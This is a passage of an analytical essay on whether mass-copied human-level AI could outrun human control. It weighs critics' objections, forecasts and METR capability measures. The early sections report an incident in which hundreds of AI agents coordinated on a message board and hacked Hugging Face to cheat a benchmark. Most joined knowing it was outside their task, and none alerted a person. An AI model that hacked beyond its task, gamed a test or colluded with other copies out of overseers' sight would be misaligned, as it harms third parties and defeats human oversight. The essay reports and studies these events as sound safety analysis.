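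Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. They had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications closely. Nothing they report suggests that the agents, which were trying to pass a test, planned to take power from people.

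### Sacrifice and refusal

Some of the agents behaved rather like members of Shulman's superorganisms, volunteering for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but might help the others. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, then reasoned that the benefit to many others outweighed its own loss.

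The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose, because many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer. An agent with more to lose could be less generous. The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, because the risk to its score seemed greater than the benefit. But Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents freeloading on others' work.

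The group was not unanimous either. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. More often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

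### How much the incident shows about copies

The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can coordinate without being told to, and can achieve things together that they probably could not have achieved alone. Nobody has shown that these models were at human level, so coordination may not require human-level AI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot.

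It is less clear that they cooperated because they were copies. About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group included agents with different weights. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain situations. They may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. OpenAI adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

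The agents had little reason to compete, either. Each wanted to pass its own test, but one agent's success did not hurt the others, and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what copies would do if they had to fight over chips or power. It also lasted only days, whereas the rebels in Karnofsky's main scenario behave well until they have a good chance of winning. These agents seldom tried to hide from people, and similar activity a few days earlier had caused an outage that led OpenAI to investigate.

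The evidence has limits too. OpenAI restricted the investigation to seven questions and a period ending on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves or examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some LessWrong commenters thought these terms made the report less than fully independent, but another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data.

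Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of it. They did not catch it lying, but it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Sumner's reviewers show that copies can find each other's mistakes when instructed to look for them. A company that relied on copies to report a conspiracy among other copies would need them to be just as critical of each other's motives.

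After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Because those agents were copies of the same model, OpenAI could address their shared flaw with one decision. This worked because OpenAI controlled the weights. A thief who had stolen them could have kept running as many copies as the available chips allowed.

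## What do critics mean when they call the scenario Hollywood-like?

A prediction can sound like the plot of a film and still come true. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents organised themselves and broke into another company's computers, which would have sounded like fiction ten years ago. Critics who call the scenario Hollywood-like usually have a more specific complaint. Some think the change comes too suddenly. Others think the story gives too much power to a single machine, or that the machines behave too much like people. The copying argument is a much better reply to some of these complaints than to others.

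### What films leave out

In a 2017 essay, Brooks lists "Hollywood scenarios" as the sixth of seven "deadly sins" of AI prediction. A typical science fiction film, he writes, adds one new thing to the world and leaves everything else as it was. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, the detective calls an almost perfect artificial human from a coin-operated pay phone. Changing only one thing makes sense for aliens, who could turn up any day, but not for a technology, because many others develop alongside it.

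Brooks thinks many AI researchers make the same mistake. Long before any machine wanted to get rid of people, there would be less intelligent but belligerent machines, and before them grumpy ones and annoying ones. People would adjust the machines and their own surroundings along the way, so the dangerous machines would not surprise them. He is responding in particular to fears of machines whose goals conflict with ours and machines that hate us. He blames belief in the singularity mostly on a different mistake, the assumption that exponential growth will continue.

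In August 2024, the journalist Timothy B. Lee published an essay on the comparison in Understanding AI, titled *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. His main example is *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. In the film, about six mathematicians build a machine, Turing has an idea in a bar, and the machine breaks the German codes in under three minutes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and spent months refining their methods.

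Lee finds similar simplifications in stories of AI doom, which feature one moment that changes everything, one super-AI, and machines with human characters. But he thinks it silly to dismiss these stories as science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. His main target is Bostrom's account of a single AI that improves itself and takes over the world. Like Brooks, he says little about copying itself.

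Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, from about 2014, is much harsher and calls belief in the singularity a faith based on science fiction. Its best observation is that writers tend to skip the birth of the AI. In *The Terminator*, the military system Skynet simply "got smart". In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American and a Soviet defence computer exchange messages and merge into one all-knowing mind within minutes. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, says in the article that nobody who has done real programming expects to "hit compile" and watch a program work perfectly and improve itself to godhood.

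Naam's remark is a good objection to sudden self-improvement but a weak one to copying, which starts after the debugging is over. A developer could spend ten years getting a program to work and then copy it in ten minutes. The copying argument still has a gap, because Premise 1 assumes a system with every skill it needs, and building one may be most of the difficulty.

### One threshold or many?

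In the simplest version of the copying argument, no machine can do a person's job on Monday, but a million can by Friday. Karnofsky's image of a hostile population on another planet is just as sudden, and it is also a story about aliens. But in his main scenario, AI systems first spread through the economy and may operate cars, robots and military drones, so the world has changed a great deal before they attack.

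Brooks would expect millions of slightly worse copies to exist before the first human-level one. He is clearly right about the numbers, since companies already run AI on a scale that Epoch AI equates with millions of workers, though only for the tasks those systems can do. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading AI company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. That would give people more warning than a workforce that appears in a week, but far less than the decades Brooks has in mind.

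Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* also describes AI's skills as "spiky", so that a system may beat experts by being superhuman in some ways while remaining incompetent in others. Whenever a model masters a skill, all its copies have it, so the sudden multiplication happens separately for each skill. Translators may face a million competitors years before lawyers do, and AI would reach human level only when it masters the last missing skill.

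Lee thinks nothing special would happen on that day. He expects AI systems to be doing most of the programming for new models long before they do all of it, so the final handover need not make the work much faster. A reader commented below his essay that self-improvement becomes a dominant force only when the last few human bottlenecks disappear.

Amdahl's law supports the reader, with people's share of the work as the bottleneck. If machines do their share instantly, a project goes twenty times faster when they do 95% of the work and a hundred times faster when they do 99%. Once machines do the last 1% too, people no longer limit the project's speed.

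Lee's conclusion would still be right if something else limited the project first. Suppose a shortage of chips for experiments limits research to a 15-fold speedup. Research would reach that speed when machines did about 93% of the work, and automating the other 7% wouldn't make it any faster. The last few percent could also take a long time to automate. Another of Lee's readers compares AI agents to self-driving cars, which seemed nearly ready for years while engineers struggled with rare situations. If the last 5% takes five years, research won't speed up suddenly, however steep the final part of the curve is.

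Programmers have already experienced something like a threshold. Fowler's *November Inflection* collects accounts of how coding changed in late 2025, after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Simon Willison describes the change as one of those moments when models get slightly better and cross "an invisible capability line", and many harder problems suddenly become possible.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy says, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have worked since. Only two months before he changed his mind, he had expected working agents to take another decade, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

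Steady progress can easily have such an effect, because the risk of error builds up over a long task. If an agent's reliability at each step rises from 95% to 99.9%, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from under 1% to about 90%. The suddenness was also partly due to the Christmas break, which Fowler notes gave busy people time to try the new tools.

These accounts weaken Lee's claim that there will be no clear turning point, at least for people in one profession. They give much less support to the idea of an immediate take-off, because coding agents became useful for one kind of work but still lacked many other skills.

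Brooks also claims that people will use the time to adapt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could count as examples of his belligerent but less intelligent machines, and their attack as the kind of early warning he expects. But a warning helps only if people act on it in time, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), commentators wondered why OpenAI had not stopped the test and paused training once it discovered the agents' message board.

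Brooks also points out that people have lived with horses for thousands of years, although horses are strong, have desires of their own, and have never been mathematically proven safe. This comparison leaves out how quickly an AI could be copied. An AI might be copied a million times over a weekend, but a mare takes about eleven months to produce a foal, so people had plenty of time to learn how to handle horses.

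### Many copies in many hands

Lee sees the large number of copies as protection. The best chess program will beat any person, but a person with an equally good program has a fair chance against it. He argues that a superhuman AI might likewise gain vast power if it were the only one, but not if everybody had their own. Someone who noticed a chatbot trying to take over the world could ask another AI for the best defence.

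He also gives a technical reason to expect this. A single running model can't use all the world's computing power efficiently, just as sixty men can't dig a hole in one second if one man takes sixty seconds. A company that wants to get the most out of a new model therefore has to run many instances and offer them to different customers.

This is a good reason to run many copies, but it doesn't follow that they will have many owners. In Amodei's description of a country of geniuses, each copy can work on an unrelated task, and one company could find a million such tasks for itself. Selling access brings in money now, but a company might keep its best model to itself if it expected to earn more from research or trading.

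Spreading the copies among many owners would not reassure Karnofsky. Cold Takes rejects the idea that a balance of power would protect people, because what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people. Lee counts the copies in other people's hands as defenders, on the assumption that they would serve their users, while Karnofsky counts them as possible attackers because they might side with one another.

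| | Copies serve their owners | Copies side with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Many owners | The copies keep each other in check, as Lee expects | People face all the copies at once, as Karnofsky fears |
| One owner | The owner has a workforce that nobody else can match | The copies have to escape the control of only one company |

Suppose that 300 million copies are running and each has a 1% chance of turning against its user. If these chances are independent, about 3 million copies will turn, and the other 297 million can help to stop them. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw in the shared weights turns all 300 million copies, and that otherwise none turn. If the copies all turn, no loyal ones remain to help. The average number of rebels is 3 million in both cases, but Lee's protection works only in the first.

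The truth is probably between these extremes, since copies have the same weights but different instructions and tasks. Most of the agents active on the message board in July 2026 joined the attack, but a few refused. Lee's protection would be stronger if the world used many models with different origins than if nearly everyone rented copies of the same two or three.

Lee and Karnofsky do agree about the danger of a lone AI. Karnofsky thinks a world with very few AIs could be even more dangerous, because a single system that copied itself would have little competition for server space. Lee similarly argues that a lone super-AI would be the hardest to contain.

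### Do copied workers have motives?

Lee answers Bostrom with the argument about many owners, and Karnofsky with the argument that AI systems are not people. He suspects that fears of being outnumbered come from an intuition that advanced AI will be greedy and ambitious. Waymo's driving software has essentially no personality and can't make long-term plans, because its state resets after every ride. ChatGPT has some personality, but it starts afresh with each conversation.

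Words such as "worker" and "clone" encourage this intuition. A human employee wants pay and rest and may want to replace the boss, so a million clones of a resentful employee sound dangerous, but software need not want any of these things. This objection fails for whole-brain emulations, because they would have the motives of the people whose brains they reproduced.

Most of the copying argument doesn't depend on whether the copies have motives. The first six premises are about ability, speed and hardware, and a million copies without ambition could still design better chips. Lee's objection matters only for premise 7, and even there, the copies might act together without human-like ambition if they had been given similar tasks.

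The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this. Lee's own newsletter, Understanding AI, reported in *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark* that nobody had explicitly asked the models to do it. In *Agents Find a Way* (2026), Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, says that talk of scheming rogue agents misses the point. He emphasizes instead that training had made the model unusually persistent and that it had no safeguards against hacking. If Shipper is right, Lee was right that AI systems need not have human motives, but they can do harm without them.

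Resetting a model after each conversation also offers less protection than Lee suggests. The reset clears a copy's context, but not the files it has written or the messages it has sent. Another copy can read these and continue the same plan. Systems that work on one task for days or weeks, as Amodei describes, have plenty of time to plan without a reset.

Lee anticipates another reply. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an AI that has to wait for human approval is slower than one that acts alone, so competition should favour AIs that act alone. Lee answers that people can leave short-term decisions to the machine and keep the important ones, as a passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination and lets the car steer. A scientific chatbot might suggest breaking into somebody's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, but Lee sees no reason to give it the power to break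 in.

One of his readers doubts that this division would last. A company run by an AI might beat one run by people, and managers who kept the final say might have to follow advice they couldn't evaluate. Lee thinks a superhuman AI should be able to explain itself, as Turing taught his methods to other mathematicians. That would help if the explanation were honest and complete, but an AI that can explain a good plan clearly can probably also make a bad one sound sensible. With a million copies at work, nobody could listen to more than a tiny fraction of their explanations.

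### Stories and probabilities

The fact that Vinge, who popularised the singularity, wrote science fiction is no evidence against him, though Popular Science emphasises it. Brooks mentions that another science fiction writer, Arthur C. Clarke, proposed in 1945 that geostationary satellites could carry radio signals around the world, and such satellites later became commonplace. Karnofsky himself describes his subject as *The Terminator* without the time travel or "the part where humans win".

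If a scenario resembles a film, that is at most a reason to examine it more carefully. Screenwriters choose events because they are exciting and leave out whatever would slow the story, such as planning permission or a broken cooling pump. A forecaster whose scenario moves at the same pace may have left out the same things.

Vivid details can also make a prediction feel more likely, even though each one makes it less likely to be true, because more has to happen. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. For example, "a company makes a million copies of its new AI, the copies take over the power grid, and AI causes a disaster in 2030" may seem more likely than "AI causes a disaster in 2030" because it is easier to imagine, but it can't be more likely.

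If a scenario requires six independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who finds every step convincing could therefore believe the whole scenario even though, by their own estimates, it is probably false.

Marcus makes a similar complaint about that forecast in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He accepts its picture of error-prone agents in mid-2025, but he thinks each later passage is less likely than the one before to come true by its stated date. He also finds the causes it gives less and less plausible and thinks it lacks any serious analysis of alternatives.

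The 26% figure depends on the steps being independent, and the steps of the copying argument probably aren't. If AI research turns out to be easier than expected, several of them become more likely at once. Suppose the research is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each step has a 98% chance if it is easy and a 62% chance if it is hard. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all six happening is 89% in the easy case and 6% in the hard case, or 47% overall.

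The steps could also work against each other. The more suddenly a million workers appeared, the more likely a frightened government would be to order the data centres to be shut down.

One way to deal with this is to estimate how likely each step is, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The LessWrong post *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* does roughly this. It sets out the argument as numbered propositions with a stated level of confidence, and makes a later proposition depend on the first two.

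Critics can misuse the multiplication too. If a critic splits the six steps into twelve and still gives each an 80% chance, the combined probability falls to 7%, even though the scenario hasn't changed. Sceptical forecasts also consist of several steps. Lee predicts that AI will do most of the programming, that people will stay in charge of it, and that each customer's copy will remain loyal to that customer, and he could be wrong about any of these.

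### How the predictions have held up

Both sides have made claims that people can now check.

| Who | Claim | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines will do any work a person can do within twenty years | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Too early |
| Naam, about 2014 | AI is producing better specialised systems and is not moving towards general ones | Wrong about language models |
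| Brooks, 2017 | No program understands a page of code as well as a beginner does | Out of date |
| Lee, 2024 | Coding agents may write 80% to 95% of the code for new models in a few years | Probably right, and sooner than he suggested |
| Lee, 2024 | Companies will need people to oversee the building of models for many years, if not always | Right so far |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Unreliable agents in mid-2025, and a model that is a great help with AI research by the end of the year | Roughly right |

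Naam's examples of narrow AI in Popular Science were a chess computer that could do nothing else and a quiz program that couldn't play chess. They were good examples at the time, but a single language model can now write verse, answer legal questions and help to build a compiler. Naam also claims that nearly every path to superhuman machines requires understanding the human brain, but language models have made much progress without that understanding.

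Brooks's remark about code may well have been true of the programs of 2017, but he was wrong to think that AI that writes AI was still very far off. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants but called programming a narrow field. Programming is a narrow field as a share of all human work, but it is one of the most important for the copying argument because AI companies use programmers to build AI.

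His dated forecasts have done better. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his mid-2026 review of them, Brooks found no convincing demonstration of robots that carry parcels into houses or help old people wash, which he had expected in 2028 at the earliest. But many of the forecasts only rule something out before a certain year, so they count as correct however long it takes after that. The review covers cars, robots and spaceflight but not programs that write code, so it is better evidence about how soon copies could work in the physical world than about how soon they could improve AI.

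Lee's forecast about coding agents nearly came true in under two years. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, as yohasebe notes in *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). This self-reported figure covers all the company's code, not only the code for new models. Writing most of the code is also different from doing most of the research, and Anthropic says judging which research is worth doing is still among the hardest parts for AI.

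Lee also expected the number of people involved to grow as AI helped more. In Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, he counted more than 30 uses of earlier Llama models to filter or produce training data, and concluded that AI had already begun to improve AI. Yet the paper credited 736 people, compared with about 170 for Llama 2. This is some evidence against the view that copies would replace researchers all at once, but it is weak evidence about a human-level system, because the earlier Llama models could take over only small parts of the job.

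The history in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also fits his picture of gradual change. People first wrote the company's code by hand, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and then used agents that could edit whole files. But each stage lasted about two years or less, so the change was much faster than "gradual" might suggest.

Lee's argument is weakest on how much power AI systems would be given. He saw no reason to let one attack somebody else's data centre. OpenAI did not mean to let its agents do so either, but it gave them hacking tools and a test environment they could escape from. Although the danger requires a foolish decision, it is not remote if companies can make that decision by accident.

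Lee (2025), in *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, also rejected the fast take-off that *AI 2027* describes for 2027. Nobody can check yet whether that take-off will happen. His claim that people will remain in charge of building models can be tested sooner than he might have expected. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic predicts that by the end of 2028 an AI system will more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself entirely on its own.

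Clark's prediction is about what a system could do, so a company could still choose to keep people in charge. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (RSI), reports that Anthropic considers it most likely that AI will keep speeding up software engineering while people keep control of research and development. If a system reached the ability Clark describes on his schedule, human oversight would have become optional a little over four years after Lee's essay.

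## Is this a near-term concern or speculation?

Clark's schedule is much shorter than that of many researchers, who expect human-level AI to take decades. Premise 1 of the copying argument is that such a system already exists. Critics who call the argument speculative may mean that such a system is far off, that little evidence supports the argument, or that nobody needs to act on it yet.

Calling a risk distant is a different complaint from calling it unlikely. The Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day, but so far in the future that nobody needs to prepare. A fire in any particular house next year is unlikely, but the owner is still right to buy a smoke alarm.

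### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of how close AI is to doing a person's job comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. The measure, called a model's time horizon, is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers find it by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

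Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for some well-known models.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes half of the time. By May 2026 it had reached about 16 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven more doublings. If the trend continued, AI would complete year-long software projects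 half of the time by autumn 2028 at the faster rate, or by summer 2030 at the slower one.

That calculation starts from a number METR can no longer measure well. Researchers need tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had relatively few such tasks left. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anything from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In March, METR (2026) reported that its results had also become more sensitive to how the researchers analysed them. Correcting one mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, though this equals little more than a month of progress at the faster rate.

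Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since o1, whose horizon was already past this easier range.

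A larger problem is that the horizon leaves a lot out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that succeeding half of the time is a low bar, and he points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the measure covers only software work. A model with a 16-hour horizon may be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks are unlike real jobs. A program can score every task, few tasks punish mistakes or require the worker to conserve a scarce resource, and none involves working with other AI agents. METR's researchers had listed these differences themselves.

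### Results on harder tests and real work

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks with no single right answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

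Such failures are a serious problem for premise 1, because a researcher's job includes deciding what is worth testing. They are also unsurprising, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score.

Results from the AI companies' own work are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. But success varied greatly by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% on launching one and 25% on writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the chances were independent, an agent would complete all three only about 7% of the time.

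Naam, who wrongly expected in 2014 that AI would remain specialised, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous forecasts exaggerate. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in tests and in real work. On METR's tests, this had reached four hours by early 2026. On real work, he finds about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from test scores gives a figure 33 times as high as the one for OpenAI.

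A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. At four months per doubling, real work would be about 20 months behind the tests if it followed the same trend, and that delay hardly matters to someone planning for the next decade. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the horizon for real work at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But that is a short period, and researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

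So human-level AI, as defined here, did not exist in late 2026. Companies had systems that could program for many hours without help but still failed at some tasks that an ordinary researcher handles every week.

Several older reasons for expecting human-level AI to be far off are no longer true. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, an undated sceptical page, says that each AI system does one narrow task and is typically useless for others. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, noted that nearly all recent advances depended on large amounts of labelled data, and that general learning remained unsolved. Language models have since learned a wide range of skills from mostly unlabelled text.

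*Three AI Futures*, a more recent opinion piece, also finds little evidence that AI is close to human level. It argues that language models are inherently prone to make things up, and that nobody knows how to represent common sense in a form a computer can process. The objection about reliability still has force, but the one about common sense is weaker, because language models have picked up a good deal of it without anyone writing it down for them.

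### What the forecasts are about

Expert forecasts differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. The AI Futures Project forecast when an AI could do the work of the best human coder. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has separate questions about a "weakly general" system and a more general one. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition of AGI when it asked a panel of experts and a group of forecasters with strong track records. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about machines that could do all human work.

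| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI does the work of the best human coder | 2028 to 2030, depending on the forecaster |
| Metaculus, July 2026, weaker question | One system passes tests that include a conversation, a school exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, stronger question | One system passes a longer conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
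| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, strong forecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, 2023, by task | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023, by occupation | People could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

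The AI Impacts survey gives the best evidence of how much wording matters. The last two dates are 69 years apart, even though both questions went to researchers in the same survey and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Wording therefore made more difference here than the choice of experts does in most comparisons of this kind. The survey is old by the standards of the field, but even then the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027.

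The Forecasting Research Institute's date is conditional on most of its expert panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the unconditional median is later.

The definition most relevant to the copying argument lies somewhere between these. The AI must do more than write code, but it doesn't need to assemble a model car. Premise 1 also doesn't require it to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, so a system good enough to copy could arrive before the Institute's panel would recognise AGI.

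Much of the disagreement that definitions don't explain is about how fast AI will progress from here. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sharpened this dispute by concluding that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to that view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI capable of fully improving itself less than a year away, but allows that the estimates may be wrong.

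A doubled pace does not by itself justify such short periods. Someone who expected AGI in 2050, 24 years away, would expect it in 2038 if all progress became twice as fast. For AGI to arrive by 2027, the pace would have to keep rising, which is the feedback loop of premise 5. METR's estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in judgement. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them rather than worked alone.

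AI Impacts also asked about the argument for that feedback loop, in which AI would do nearly all research and development and technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years as a result. About half of the respondents gave the argument roughly even odds or better. In the group's 2022 survey, however, the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. So the typical researcher took an intelligence explosion seriously but thought a fast take-off unlikely.

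### Does the argument rest on evidence?

Dubhashi and Lappin thought the case for dangerous superintelligence rested largely on "mere logical possibility". Many disasters are logically possible, they pointed out, and society can't prepare for all of them. They wanted a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of the technology behind it, as scientists have for climate change and gene editing. They judged the chance of a singularity to be extremely small, at least for the foreseeable future.

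That complaint was fair in 2017, when nobody could point to a system worth copying. Now anyone can measure how long a new copy takes to start, count the chips available to run it, or record what happens when hundreds of copies work together. Evidence for the feedback loop is much weaker. Estimates of its strength fall on both sides of the threshold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The argument as a whole is therefore more than a mere possibility but less than established science.

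James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, makes a different complaint about evidence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, he traces the idea of superintelligence from Cold War strategists through online communities to Bostrom and the AI companies. He thinks its supporters preferred thought experiments to data, and made imaginary dangers look scientific by sorting them into neat categories. He also notes that since the mid-twentieth century, forecasters have promised human-level AI within about two decades.

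Those failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but not to assume that the next forecast must fail too. The history of an idea also doesn't show whether it is true. O'Sullivan grants that the abstract work clarified questions of control, ethics and long-term risk, and that this later helped more practical safety research.

### The objection from present harms

O'Sullivan is mainly concerned with the present effects of talk about superintelligence, which he calls "politics masked as predictions". He argues that companies that warn of catastrophe while building the technology present themselves as its only responsible guardians, and use this to justify huge investments and light regulation. He also argues that governments give less attention to people AI already affects, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm monitors. He points out that a 2023 American executive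 order placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two long-standing critics of the AI industry, updated this objection in *「超知能」近づく？*, an article for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argue that the incident was a security failure, and that calling the system a "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. This is a useful correction, since OpenAI chose the test and the safeguards. But the danger can still be real, because a company can be fully responsible for a system it failed to control.

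Dubhashi and Lappin considered unemployment the most worrying present danger. They warned in 2017 that automation was beginning to threaten accountants and medical and legal consultants, and that governments had no plausible plans for the upheaval. They hoped people working with machines would achieve more than either could alone, but doubted this would be enough.

Unemployment is also one of the most likely results of copying human-level AI, even without an intelligence explosion or a takeover. If a company could copy one competent accountant a million times, accountants would face the problem Dubhashi and Lappin described, only much faster. *Three AI Futures* argues that present problems such as hype, constant surveillance of workers, and replacing people instead of helping them work better raise the risk of a future in which uncaring automated systems control people's lives.

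The objection is strongest as a point about limited time and money. A legislator who spends a year on rules for superintelligence may not get round to the rules for warehouse software. But how often this happens depends on politics, not on whether human-level AI is near.

### Reasons to prepare under uncertainty

One reply is that preparation takes longer than a fast take-off would. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first prohibitions applied in February 2025. The take-off in *AI 2027* lasts nine months. If governments waited for proof that such a take-off had begun, a law passed at the European pace would first apply about three years after the take-off ended. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore of the research organisation RAND says now is the time to prepare.

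Another reply is that even an unlikely event can deserve some work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that copied AI causes a disaster that kills a million people, and that precautions would lower that chance to 4.5%. The precautions would save 5,000 lives on average, which would justify a substantial budget.

The same reasoning can be abused, because if the disaster is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify spending almost anything. Dubhashi and Lappin's objection fully applies to such arguments. The probability must therefore be based on some evidence, and the precautions must have a reasonable chance of working. A 5% chance of human-level AI within ten years is lower than most of the forecasts above suggest, but the chance of a disaster also depends on all the later premises.

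Measures that would be worthwhile anyway are the easiest to justify. Companies that protect their model weights from thieves reduce the risk of ordinary crime today and make it harder for anyone to run many copies of a stolen model later. Rules that require companies to report incidents and pay for the damage they cause would address part of Gebru and Bender's complaint and give early warning of copies acting together. Better support for people who lose their jobs would help whether automation took three years or thirty.

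A government with a small budget would have to weigh some measures against each other. Auditing hiring software for bias does little to address an intelligence explosion, and a job applicant whom the software has already rejected gains little from a limit on training compute. Tight control of model weights could worsen O'Sullivan's problem by leaving a few companies in control of the most powerful systems.

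### The calls for a slower pace

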